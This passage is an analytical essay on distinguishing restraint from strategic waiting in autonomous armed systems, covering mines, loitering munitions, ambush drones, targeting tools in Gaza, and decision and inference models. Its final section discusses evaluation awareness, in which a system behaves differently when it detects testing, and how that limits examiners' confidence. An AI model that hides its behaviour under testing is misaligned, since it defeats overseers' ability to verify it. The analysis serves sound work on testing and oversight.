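# Telling restraint from strategic waiting in autonomous armed systems

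## What is the difference between restraint and waiting when a machine holds fire?

An autonomous armed system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and strike targets without further human action. Some drones, missiles, gun turrets and ground vehicles work this way. Such a system sometimes holds fire when a person is within reach. It may be obeying a limit that protects the person or following a rule that delays the shot until it is more likely to succeed, and the two can look the same to an observer.

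In a hypothetical case, an armed ground robot comes round the corner of a farm building and its camera picks up a man with a rifle 80 metres away. The robot's gun is loaded, its line of fire is clear and nobody is steering it. Ten seconds pass and it does not shoot. The man, the soldiers on both sides and anyone who later investigates the encounter would want to know why.

### What makes the robot autonomous

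Most official definitions of autonomous weapons are based on what a weapon can do after activation. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and it includes weapons that a supervisor could still override. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same definition, which Outlook India gives as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and point out that it covers a wide range of weapons, from missile interceptors to landmines.

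Diplomats have agreed on similar wording. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target". According to a UN transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Lundgren and Wood judge that the agreed wording largely follows the American version, with an added phrase about loss of life.

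Some autonomous weapons don't use artificial intelligence, as A News notes, and many drones leave every targeting choice to a pilot. The distinction between piloted and autonomous drones can be thin, though. Before a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, operators steered it towards the site, and its software then appears to have picked the exact object to hit.

A robot like the one at the farm goes through several steps between detection and firing. Its sensors register heat, movement, shape or speed. Software compares the reading with a target profile, a stored description of what the weapon may attack. If the match is good enough, the software tracks the object and distinguishes it from others nearby. It then checks any conditions the designers or operators have set, such as a permitted area, a minimum distance from friendly troops or approval from a human.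 The gun receives a fire command only after these checks. A hold can occur at any of these steps.

A weapon may also not fire because it is broken. Lundgren and Wood object that the standard view defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do, so a strict reading excludes malfunctioning weapons from the definition and from any regulation that relies on it. They add the words "if properly functioning" to close the gap. With that change, a robot that has not fired because its turret has seized is still an autonomous weapon.

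### Four kinds of held fire

Every hold comes from a decision rule, which maps what the system senses to whether it strikes, holds or leaves. The robot at the farm could be running any of several rules.

A machine shows restraint if its reason for holding fire would still apply when it had a better chance to strike. Suppose operators have set a gun to fire on vehicles and never on people. A man can walk to within 10 metres of it, stop and turn his back, and the gun still won't fire. A rule against firing on anyone who has surrendered would work the same way, although recognising surrender is itself a hard problem.

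Strategic waiting, or tactical delay, means that the robot holds fire because a later strike is expected to serve its aim, or its user's aim, better. In an invented example, the robot's gun has a 60 per cent chance of hitting an approaching man now, at 80 metres, and would have a 90 per cent chance at 30 metres. The software estimates an 80 per cent chance that he will keep coming, and if he turns back there will be no later shot. Waiting therefore gives a 72 per cent chance of a hit (0.8 × 0.9), against 60 per cent for firing now, so a rule that maximises the chance of a hit holds fire. The same rule fires once the estimate that he will keep coming falls below two-thirds. If the man hesitates and the estimate drops to 60 per cent, waiting gives only a 54 per cent chance of a hit, and the gun fires at once.

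Few machines would need to do this calculation in the field. An engineer can do it beforehand and write a single line of code that makes the robot open fire at 30 metres. This is still strategic waiting, even though the plan to strike later is the engineer's and nothing in the robot represents it. An ambush drone, which lands near a route and stays still until a target passes, can wait in this way.

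Conditional restraint means holding fire for a reason that lapses at some point, without planning to strike later. Operators might bar a robot from firing on people until a ceasefire ends at 18:00, or until someone shoots at the operators' own patrol. Under the 18:00 rule, the robot holds fire at 17:59 even if it has a perfect shot at a man. If he has gone home by 18:00, the rule has not failed, whereas a robot waiting to strike would have missed its chance. If he is still there, the rule no longer protects him.

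Even if all restraint is conditional, it differs from waiting in what ends it. A man who surrenders and then picks up his rifle again loses the protection of a surrender rule because he has changed the fact the rule depends on. A robot that holds fire only until six o'clock will then shoot even though nothing about the man has changed. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, and a rule that gives way when the robot's own side is in danger is close to it.

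The remaining case is the default hold, which comes from a fault, a lost link, low confidence in the target or a missing human approval. The software may have matched the man to its target profile at 55 per cent when the threshold is 90, or a jammer may have cut the radio link the robot needs to get an operator's approval. This is neither restraint nor strategic waiting, because nobody has chosen to spare the man or to hold fire until a better moment to attack him.

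### What would happen if things were different

Soldiers hold fire for different reasons. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers, an episode Michael Walzer discusses in *Just and Unjust Wars*. A platoon might instead hold fire because it has orders to wait until the enemy is close. For a while, an onlooker would see much the same thing in both cases, armed men not shooting at an enemy in view. But the platoon opens fire when the enemy comes closer, whereas a closer view of the man would hardly have made Orwell more willing to shoot him.

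So the difference lies in what the soldier or the machine would do in circumstances that have not arisen. Three such circumstances matter most for the machine.

| Kind of held fire | If the shot improves | If time runs out | If nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Strategic waiting | Fires once the shot is good enough | Fires, if a poor shot is better than none | May fire sooner, if being seen was a reason to delay |
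| Conditional restraint | Holds | May fire, if the deadline is where the ground lapses | Holds |
| Default hold | Holds, unless the change also removes the cause | Holds | Holds |

Ten seconds without firing at 80 metres is consistent with every row of the table, and even a further observation can mislead. The robot that held fire because its match stood at 55 per cent fires when the man walks to 30 metres, because he fills more of the camera's image and the match rises above 90 per cent. A robot waiting for a better shot would behave the same way, but this robot's rule ignored the chance of a hit. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to improve the shot without improving the picture, for instance by having the man stand still at the same distance.

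The last column also needs care. A robot running simple mission software has no input for detecting observers, so their absence doesn't change its behavior. The people behind it may still change its settings once journalists have left. More complex software could in principle detect that it is being observed.

There can also be more than one reason for holding fire. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back to his own trench; the trousers were only part of the reason he didn't shoot. The farm robot might likewise have both a rule against firing on people and a dead radio link. Either is enough to stop it from firing, so if it still held fire after the link was repaired, that alone would not show that the link had played no part.

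### What a refrainer must be able to do

Philosophers of action have a literature on people who do not do things, and it helps to sort these cases. Its starting point is that refraining differs from merely not acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* sets out a widely endorsed analysis in symbols:

RF*p* = BA ¬BA*p*

Here BA stands for "the agent brings it about that" and ¬ for "not". An agent refrains from *p* if she brings it about that she does not bring about *p* (BA¬BA*p*), so inaction alone (¬BA*p*) is not enough. On another analysis, which goes back to Georg Henrik von Wright in 1963, an agent refrains if she is able to act but does not, so a robot with no ammunition cannot refrain from firing.

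Clarke's *Negative Agency* gives a fuller list of conditions for refraining. An agent refrains from an action at a given time if she has the ability and opportunity to do it, believes that she can, intends not to, and is aware that she is not doing it. The intention must also be what stops her, and it must leave her in control of whether she acts. She would fail this last condition if forming the intention made her suddenly fall asleep. Clarke proposes these conditions as jointly sufficient and allows that some cases of refraining meet a different set.

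The robot at the farm has ability and opportunity, because the gun is loaded and the man is in range. It can also meet a version of the control condition, since a constraint that blocks the fire command while tracking and aiming continue resembles an intention that leaves the agent in control. A software crash would be more like the sudden sleep. The conditions of belief, intention and awareness are harder to meet, because the robot has at most stand-ins for them: a variable that marks a shot as available, a flag that blocks it, and perhaps a line in a log.

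Machines that all count as restrained can also differ in how they hold fire. Brand, in *The Language of Not Doing* (1971), described a policeman who keeps himself from shooting a fleeing suspect. In Clarke's retelling, in *Freedom, Responsibility, and Omitting to Act*, the policeman tenses his arm to hold it at his side, and he may be strongly tempted to shoot and still refrain freely. Most refraining takes less effort, as when someone decides against a chocolate and just lets her arms hang. Engineers can build robots that refrain in either way. In one robot, the targeting software issues a fire command and a separate interlock cancels it; in another, the rule never produces a command against a person at all. Both hold fire on the man at 80 metres, but the first will shoot him if the interlock fails.

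The same literature explains why the observer's task is hard. Clarke (2012), in *Absence of action*, argues that in many cases an omission is only the absence of an action, with no event or object that constitutes it. If so, a camera pointed at the robot can record only a robot standing still. Kärki (2019), in *Investigating the Other Side of Agency*, warns that an outside observer can easily confuse intentional omissions with passivity, and concludes that researchers should listen to the agents themselves. A robot's code and records are the nearest substitute for an agent's own account.

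Clarke's conditions separate restraint and waiting from the default hold, but not from each other. A sniper who lets a man come closer before firing meets every condition. He can shoot now, knows it, intends not to shoot *now*, and stays in control, so he is refraining at this moment just as much as Orwell was. Telling restraint from waiting requires knowing how far the intention extends. Clarke mentions refraining from smoking for twenty years, which is different from refusing one cigarette. An observer at the farm sees only a single instance of holding fire, not how far the intention behind it extends.

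### Whether a machine can show restraint at all

Some philosophers would deny that a machine can show restraint in the sense that matters morally. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that moral judgement cannot be written down as a set of rules for a computer to follow. The second, which does not depend on the first, is that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons, because it cannot take anything as a reason. They compare it with a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules of war but is unmoved by what makes them right. Most people would be uneasy about an army of such soldiers even if it never broke those rules.

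By this argument, the robot at the farm may leave the man alive, but it does not spare him. Purves and colleagues regard the lack of right reasons as a serious objection, but not as grounds for an absolute ban, because other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers.

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that autonomous weapons execute targeting rules that humans gave them beforehand and do not "decide" anything. When such a weapon kills, whoever determined what it would target made the decision to kill. Heller is answering critics who say that only a human may decide to take a life, but his reasoning also applies to restraint. If the robot does not decide to kill, it does not decide to spare anyone either, and any restraint belongs to the people who set the rule. We can still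 require the robot to have a reliable disposition not to strike where the rule forbids it.

Heller also does not think much is lost if machines lack compassion. He argues that compassion is irrelevant to compliance with the laws of war, that stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion does good, and that compassion sometimes leads to bad outcomes. He expects autonomous weapons to comply with the law better than human soldiers ever have, a forecast that depends on continued improvement in sensors and AI.

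Orwell's soldier is an awkward case for this position. A half-dressed enemy who has not surrendered is generally a lawful target, so a robot that only complied perfectly with the law could have shot him. Heller can accept this, since his claim is about legal compliance, not mercy beyond what the law demands. A designer could also add a rule about men holding up their trousers. But the next case would involve something else, such as a man washing or reading a letter, which supports the objection to writing moral judgement down as rules.

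Much of this does not need to be settled for the man at 80 metres. If Purves and colleagues are right, he owes the robot no gratitude and has no grounds to appeal to its mercy, and Heller's account gives him no more reason to do either. On both views, there is still a fact about whether the gun would fire if he came closer or if the clock reached six. The four kinds of held fire can be read as decision rules, without any claim about whether the machine has a mind.

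On both views, someone chose the rule for a purpose, and sometimes only that purpose distinguishes restraint from waiting. Take again the line of code that makes a robot open fire at 30 metres. One engineer may have picked that distance because the gun rarely misses there, and another because the camera can reliably tell a rifle from a spade at that range. Both robots run the same program, but the first is waiting and the second is taking a precaution against killing farmers.

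## Which armed machines already wait, and for what?

Weapon builders used delays long before they had software. In 1776, according to *Development of Minewarfare*, a history from MCDOA, a British association of mine warfare and diving officers, Sergeant Ezra Lee steered a one-man submersible across New York harbour. He tried to screw a clock-delayed charge into the keel of the British flagship HMS Eagle but could not get through the ship's copper sheathing. A year later David Bushnell, the submersible's inventor, floated a keg of explosive with a trigger device towards the frigate HMS Cerberus, but it drifted past and sank a schooner anchored behind her.

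A clock sets off the charge at a set time, whatever is nearby. A trigger sets it off when something disturbs the trigger, even if that isn't the intended ship. Many waiting weapons since then have used a clock, a trigger or both.

### Mines that count ships

Lundgren and Wood pointed out that the standard definition of an autonomous weapon covers landmines. It also covers most naval mines because, as with landmines, nobody has to decide when they explode once they are laid. The National Research Council's *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000) describes naval mines as small, cheap, easy to hide and hard to clear.

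Many sea mines can fire without touching a ship's hull. These influence mines, as Popular Science's *A Terrible Thing That Waits (Under the Ocean)* explains, have sensors for engine sound, vibration or the magnetic field of a ship passing overhead. An arming clock may keep the firing mechanism inactive for a set time after the crew lays the mine, from eight minutes to ten days for air-laid mines. Once the mine is live, a ship counter may still delay firing. The counter adds one each time the sensors register a ship, and the mine explodes only when the count reaches the number the minelayer chose.

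Suppose the minelayer sets the counter to five. A minesweeper passes over the mine four times, towing gear that imitates the noise and magnetic field of a large ship so that any mine will explode at a safe distance behind it. The counter reaches four, nothing explodes, and the captain reports the channel clear. Then a tanker comes through, the counter reaches five, and the mine explodes underneath it. One more pass by the sweeper would have set off the mine harmlessly, but the captain had no way of knowing the counter's setting. If the arming clock had still been running during the sweep, none of the four passes would have counted, and a fifth would not have set off the mine either.

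A ship counter keeps a naval mine from detonating until a set number of ships have passed. The minelayer expects the early traffic over a new minefield to include sweepers and sets the number accordingly. A US Navy course slide, FAS's *Mine Counter-Counter Measures (MCCM)*, lists ship counters and arming delays among the devices that make mines harder to clear. The counter is a pure case of strategic waiting, even though it cannot judge whether the fifth ship is worth more than the first.

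The arming clock is harder to classify. According to Vernon Link, a British naval heritage site, devices of this kind are fitted to complicate clearance and to make the mine safer. Delaying arming so that the minelayer can get away is conditional restraint, because the reason for waiting ends once the ship is out of danger, while delaying it until the sweepers have finished is strategic waiting. The same clock, set to the same number of hours, may serve either purpose or both.

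Someone on the shore would see open water and four safe crossings. Each crossing would look like more evidence that the channel was safe, but it would also bring the mine closer to firing.

### Munitions that circle until a radar switches on

A loitering munition is a cross between a missile and a drone. It flies to an area, circles while it looks for a target, and destroys itself by diving into the target. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that people steered most of these weapons by remote control, and that only four models in service, all Israeli, could find, track and attack targets with no human help after launch. The oldest, the Harpy, grew out of Israel's experience of attacking air defences in Lebanon in 1982.

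Before launch, operators decide where the munition may attack, how long it may circle and what type of target it may hit. It flies to the area by satellite navigation or along a programmed route, then turns on a seeker that detects radar emissions. When the seeker finds a radar that matches the programmed target type, the munition dives at it. A later version, the Harpy NG, can circle for nine hours. Most loitering weapons self-destruct if no suitable target appears. International rules require a similar built-in expiry for some mines.

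For most of the time it circles, the Harpy is searching rather than holding fire, because it has nothing it can strike while every radar in the area is off. A munition can hold fire, however, when its operators have ranked the targets. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe munitions that look for a preferred target first and move on to secondary ones if they can't find it. In a hypothetical case, a munition is programmed to attack a long-range air defence radar first and a short-range one second. The short-range radar comes on after an hour, but the munition keeps circling and looking for the long-range one, even though it could already strike the short-range radar and its crew. If the long-range radar never comes on, the munition attacks the short-range radar and its crew.

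A bystander would see a small aircraft circling, perhaps for most of a working day. It won't target a farmer in the field below, but only because its anti-radar seeker can't detect him. If he walks over to the radar truck to talk to the crew, the seeker still can't detect him, so his presence won't affect whether the aircraft attacks the truck.

He also couldn't tell whether software or a person had caused the delay. The Harpy NG and a related model, the Harop, have a second mode in which an operator watches through the munition's cameras and can call off an attack until a few seconds before impact, then send the munition back to circling. Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop in this mode in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016, hitting six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers. In 2017, the fully autonomous mode seemed to be reserved for attacks on air defences. American, British and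 German programmes for similar weapons ended before any reached service, partly because of controversy over letting the weapon choose its target. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own one that it could not control at all times.

### Drones that lie beside the road

The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use ambush drones, and both call such a drone a *zhdun*, roughly "one who waits". The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, calls them "sleeper drones". It cites Ukrainian military sources who reported Russian crews using them on supply roads near Kostyantynivka in early 2026.

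The small first-person-view (FPV) drones that both sides fly by camera can usually stay in the air for no more than 20 minutes, according to Charter 97's *'Lay Wait, Then Attack'*, a summary of an earlier Forbes article. A drone that lands and turns off its motors can wait longer because its battery drains far more slowly. The first ambush drones sent video by radio, and a soldier with a detector could pick up the signal. Trench Art's *Russia's Best Drones Lie in Wait Beside the Road* credits fibre-optic cable with removing this weakness. The drone trails a cable thinner than fishing line back to its pilot, so there is no radio signal to detect or jam and the battery lasts longer. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* puts the range of such drones at over 30 kilometres.

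A Ukrainian officer with the call sign Michael, who commands the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, told Forbes how his crews set up an ambush. The news agency UNIAN and, in April 2026, Charter 97 included his account in their summaries of the article. The crews first decide what to hunt, which may be traffic on a supply route, an infantry patrol or a column of armour. They use intercepted radio traffic and reconnaissance drones to record when and where the enemy moves. The pilot then has to land the drone somewhere hidden without snagging or breaking its cable. Rain and snow can weigh the cable down, and frost can freeze it. The drone may wait for hours or all night, and Michael says the target has only a few seconds to react once the drone takes off.

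Estimates of how long a drone can wait vary widely:

| Who makes the claim | Length of the wait |
|---|---|
| Michael, Typhoon unit | Hours, or a whole night |
| A Ukrainian captain, in Dragoman's translation of an interview | A full day |
| Khomenko, a reporter, on Russian drones | Hours or days |
| Yuriy Fedorenko, commander of Ukraine's Achilles drone regiment, as UNIAN reported | Up to two weeks |
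| New Scientist, as quoted by Small Wars Journal, on Russian drones with solar panels | Indefinitely |

Fedorenko called his two weeks a "declared" time, so it is closer to a specification than a record of an ambush that lasted that long. Most of these figures also come from people fighting the war, who may be happy for the enemy to worry about every roadside. A night or a day is a safer estimate for an ordinary drone, though one with an extra power source could wait longer.

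Michael, a commander, estimates that crews use up to 10 per cent of fibre-optic drones for ambushes, and says the share is growing. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that fibre-optic models made up 70 per cent of the drones the National Guard used. If Michael's estimate held across the Guard, fibre-optic drones used for ambushes would make up at most about 7 per cent of all its drones.

A pilot at the other end of the drone's cable watches the road and decides when to take off, so the drone is not an autonomous armed system in the strict sense. Its closest predecessor is the controlled mine, which, according to Vernon Link, an operator can fire by cable at a time of his choosing. The drone pilots have to stare at a screen for hours, and Michael names their fatigue as one of the main problems. Artificial intelligence could relieve them, but he objects to a fully autonomous version.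 He says it may be technically possible, but that it crosses a critical line by removing the human decision about the choice of target.

Where his line falls depends on what the software does. A program that woke a dozing pilot when something moved on the road would leave the pilot to decide whether to launch the drone, but one that launched the drone itself would not. If that second program had learned from recorded ambushes when to launch, there might be no written rule for the delay. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses an unconfirmed report that ten drones cut their communications link in a test around mid-2024, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck with no human involved in the final decision. An ambush drone that chose its own target would need much the same ability, although it would wait for targets rather than search for them.

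A passer-by who sees a quadcopter lying in the grass cannot easily tell whether it is waiting in ambush or has crashed, run out of power or lost its cable. A strand of fibre nearby proves little, because discarded cable litters large areas of Ukrainian farmland and forest. Heat is more informative. Michael says the electronics stay warm even in sleep mode, and a motionless drone is a bright target for a thermal camera at night. But heat shows only that the drone has power. A drone whose cable has just snapped may look just as bright, but its pilot can no longer launch it, so it is a default hold and not an ambush.

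Both sides send patrol drones with thermal cameras to destroy ambush drones on the ground. Troops also shoot at still drones on sight, since a live one may kill a driver and shooting a dead one only wastes some ammunition. *Ukrainian ground drone guns down Russian FPV "sleeper drone" lying in wait*, from Censor.NET, describes a video in which the operator of a Ukrainian ground robot spots a Russian drone on a road and destroys it with the robot's machine gun. Fedorenko says his regiment follows a set procedure before sending a soldier, a vehicle or a robot into an area. He puts the flight from ambush to impact at 30 to 40 seconds, which is longer than Michael's few seconds but still gives a truck driver very little time.

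### Waiting for a man to come home

People and software can also share the work of waiting. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into how the Israeli military chose targets in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender, which marked people as suspected members of armed groups, and a tracking tool called "Where's Daddy?".

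According to the officers, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the war's early weeks. An officer might spend about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The tracking tool followed the listed men and, Abraham reports, alerted the army when one of them entered his family home. Aircraft then bombed the house, usually at night. The army struck homes because the men were easier to locate there, according to an extract from the investigation in Longreads (2024). The Conversation quotes one officer as saying that the army bombed homes "without hesitation, as a first option".

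The tool's one task was to detect when a target was home, and it could fail. Human Rights Watch (2024) writes only that it "purports to determine" when a target is in a particular place. Another of Abraham's sources, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), recalled that many times "we attacked a house, but the person wasn't even home". This can happen if the target leaves after the tool signals his arrival but before the bomb falls.

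The Israeli military "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing people in their homes, and says its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. In a public explanation in June 2024, quoted in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), it said that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes" and denied that they selected targets autonomously. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

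The two accounts are closer than they look on who did the waiting. If people approved every strike, as the military says, then whenever a strike was held until a man was at home, people chose to wait and the software only signalled when he was there. The approval step doesn't rule out the practice the officers described, because an officer can approve each strike and still wait for the tool's signal. How often this happened and whether it was policy remain in dispute. Abraham relies on testimony from unnamed insiders, and the military relies on its own statement about its conduct.

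If the officers' account is accurate, this was strategic waiting, and the better chance was the one that was easier to find. "Where's Daddy?" fires no weapons, so it is not an autonomous armed system, but a neighbour would have had the same trouble as the man at the farm. The neighbour might have seen a listed man walk to the market and back in daylight without being attacked. That would not have meant anyone had decided to spare him, and the delay moved the danger to a place where his family was asleep.

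A commander might also wait to strike a man until he leaves home, to protect the people inside. The same delay would be restraint towards the family and strategic waiting towards the man. A neighbour who saw the house still standing in the morning could not tell whether the commander was sparing the family or waiting for a later chance to strike the man.

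## When can watching or testing separate the two?

A house still standing in the morning is evidence that a commander has spared it only if a commander who was waiting would probably have struck by then. Likewise, a robot's held fire is evidence of restraint only if a waiting robot would probably have fired already. An observer can use a small model of waiting to work out how strong this evidence is.

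### When a waiting robot fires

Mathematicians call this kind of problem optimal stopping. At each moment the robot can take the shot it has or hold out for a later one. Its best rule is to fire as soon as a shot now is worth at least as much as the expected value of waiting. In symbols:

V(now) = max { g(now), E[V(next)] }

Here g is the value of firing at once, V is the value of the situation if the robot makes the best choice at every step, and E is the probability-weighted average over what may happen next. The robot fires when g is at least the average of V.

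Suppose the man at the farm is standing behind a low wall, with only his head and shoulders showing. A shot now would hit with probability 0.4. With probability 0.7 he will step into the open, where a shot would hit with probability 0.9. Otherwise he will leave through the barn and there will be no later shot. Waiting gives a 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 probability of a hit, which is more than 0.4, so a robot that maximises its chance of a hit holds fire, as does a robot with a rule against firing on people.

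While the man stays behind the wall, the two robots look the same to an observer. Their decision rules are observationally equivalent, meaning that they produce the same behaviour in everything the observer has seen. If he leaves through the barn, which happens three times in ten, the observer still can't tell the robots apart. They behave differently only if he steps into the open. The waiting robot then has a shot worth 0.9 and can expect nothing better, so it fires, while the restrained robot does not.

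If the robot were only waiting for a chance to strike, an observer would expect it to fire when the man is in the open. But how clear an opportunity that moment is depends on what the robot is waiting for. Suppose its aim is to hit as many men as possible. With probability 0.6 a second man will join the first, and a burst would then hit 1.7 men on average; otherwise the first man walks off. Waiting would yield an average of 0.6 × 1.7 = 1.02 hits, against 0.9 for firing at once, so this robot holds fire even with a man in plain view. An observer who assumed that its aim was to hit anyone at all would mistake this for restraint. The loitering munition that skips a short-range radar because its operators ranked a long-range one higher could mislead an observer in the same way.

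### How much a hold is worth

An observer can use Bayes' rule to update the odds that a robot is restrained rather than waiting. When the robot holds fire, the observer multiplies the starting odds by the probability that a restrained robot would have held fire at that moment, divided by the probability that a waiting robot would have. The probabilities in these examples are illustrative and don't describe any real weapon.

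If the observer starts with even odds, the odds stay even while the man is behind the wall, however long the observer watches, because both robots are certain to hold fire and the likelihood ratio is therefore 1. The captain who swept a channel four times had the same difficulty, since a mine with its counter set to five would not have detonated on any of those passes.

The likelihood ratio changes when the target is in the open. Suppose a waiting robot holds fire at 5 per cent of clear opportunities, perhaps because its tracker briefly loses the man, while a restrained robot always holds fire. One hold in the open then multiplies the odds of restraint by 1/0.05, or 20, and raises the observer's confidence in restraint from 50 to 95 per cent. A second hold raises it to 99.8 per cent. An observer who began at nine to one against restraint would reach 69 per cent after one hold and 98 per cent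 after two.

These figures assume that the robot is either restrained or waiting. It could also be holding fire by default because its radio link is dead, and it would then hold in the open as reliably as a restrained robot. If the observer starts by giving restraint, waiting and a default hold a probability of one third each, two holds in the open reduce the probability of waiting to about 0.1 per cent but leave the other two at about 50 per cent each. An examiner can separate those two by presenting a target that the rule allows, such as an empty truck, because a robot with a dead link won't fire at that either.

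Conditional restraint needs yet another kind of test, because a robot ordered not to fire on people until 18:00 will pass every test held before then.

If the robot fires when the man steps into the open, that is more conclusive than if it holds fire, because it shows that the robot has no rule against ever firing on people. It doesn't prove that the robot was waiting for a better shot, because the man's step into the open also gives the camera a better picture.

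### Inferring an aim from behaviour

Since a clear opportunity depends on the robot's aim, an observer might try to work out the aim first. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. They describe an aim as a reward function, which scores how good each situation or action is for the agent, and try to recover that function from the agent's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the main obstacle, which is that many reward functions make the same observed behaviour optimal. For example, holding fire on a man behind a wall is optimal for a robot that scores points for any hit, for one that scores only by hitting two men at once, and for one that loses points whenever it shoots a person.

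In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate the sources of this ambiguity. Some of it is harmless, because doubling every score changes nothing the agent does. Some is unavoidable, because any behavior is optimal for an agent that scores everything equally. The rest comes from watching the agent in too few settings, and an experimenter can remove it. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who is free to choose the settings can recover the reward function, up to its units, with a small number of experiments, provided that the agent always acts optimally and does not score everything equally. If only certain settings are available, it is nearly as good to pick, each time, the one expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions.

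This is a reason to stage scenes for the robot at the farm rather than just watch it. An examiner could move a dummy from behind the wall into the open, then add a second dummy, then take both away. Each scene would expose a kind of waiting robot that the others would not.

Changing how much the robot values later rewards can also help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that an observer can narrow down an agent's reward function by watching it act under two different discount factors, which set how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. Their result covers agents that favour better actions without choosing them every time. In the wall example, if the waiting robot multiplies the value of a later hit by d, it holds fire only while d × 0.63 is more than 0.4, so d must be above about 0.63. A battery that will probably die within a minute has much the same effect as a low d. With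 such a battery, the waiting robot takes the poor shot at the man behind the wall, while the restrained robot still holds fire.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent pursues its aim competently. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. A robot that fires as soon as the man steps out might be a competent hunter, or it might be trying to spare him and always choosing the worst possible action for that aim.

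Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account doesn't rule out the second explanation, absurd as it sounds. This reversed account is about as simple as the sensible one, and some empty accounts, such as one in which the planner ignores the reward function, are simpler than both. More observation doesn't help either, since their observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. They conclude that the observer has to make assumptions about the agent that can't be inferred from its behaviour.

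This is less of a problem for the man behind the wall than for someone trying to learn what people value. If the man knew what the robot would do in every situation, he would know whether it would fire at him in the open or after six o'clock, which is most of what he wants to know. The only thing he would not know is its purpose. The two engineers, for example, chose the same 30-metre firing distance for different reasons, and no test can separate their robots because the robots always behave the same way.

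### When a machine recognises the test

A real examiner can test a robot in only a few of the situations it might face. The arithmetic so far also depends on the assumption that the robot behaves in a test as it would in the field. That assumption fails under test recognition, also called evaluation awareness, in which the robot behaves differently because it detects signs that someone is testing it.

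A machine can behave differently under testing without being intelligent. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples from ordinary products. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. HP printers accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a later software update, which HP had programmed to take effect only after several months. The difference can also arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers wanted digital organisms that copied themselves slowly, and checked the copying rate during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly at all other times.

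Even simple drone mission software may respond to something that happens to be present only on the test range, and a manufacturer that knows the inspection date can load different settings for that day.

Now suppose that, with probability 0.8, a waiting robot recognises the whole test series and holds fire throughout. With probability 0.2 it doesn't, and it lets each clear opportunity pass 5 per cent of the time as before. The probability that it passes n tests is

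0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05ⁿ

which never falls below 0.8. From even odds, the examiner's confidence in restraint can therefore never exceed 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 56 per cent. The first test brings it to 55.2 per cent, and a thousand more would add less than half a percentage point.

The result is quite different if the robot has an independent 80 per cent chance of recognising each test. It then passes any one test with probability 0.81 and ten in a row with probability 0.12, so ten clear holds raise the examiner's confidence in its restraint to 89 per cent.

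| Clear opportunities passed | Confidence if the robot never recognises a test | Confidence if it recognises each test independently | Confidence if it recognises the whole series or none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.2% | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 60.4% | 55.5% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 74.1% | 55.6% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 89.2% | 55.6% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 98.5% | 55.6% |

Which column applies depends on what gives the tests away. If every test uses the same range and the same dummy, a robot that recognises one test will probably recognise them all. If different crews stage the tests in different places, its chances of recognising each one are closer to independent. Where the last column applies, an examiner who starts from even odds can become at most 1/(1 + r) confident that the robot is restrained, where r is the probability that a waiting robot recognises the series. An examiner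 with extra time would therefore do better to disguise the series than to lengthen it. Cutting r from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the ceiling from 56 to 67 per cent, and cutting it to 0.05 raises the ceiling to 95 per cent.

Reliability engineers meet the same problem when they certify safety software. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study software that must respond correctly whenever a demand arises, such as the protection system of a nuclear power plant. In their model, x is the probability of a failure on any one demand and λ is the probability that another failure follows a failure. The software passes n tests in a row with probability

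(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

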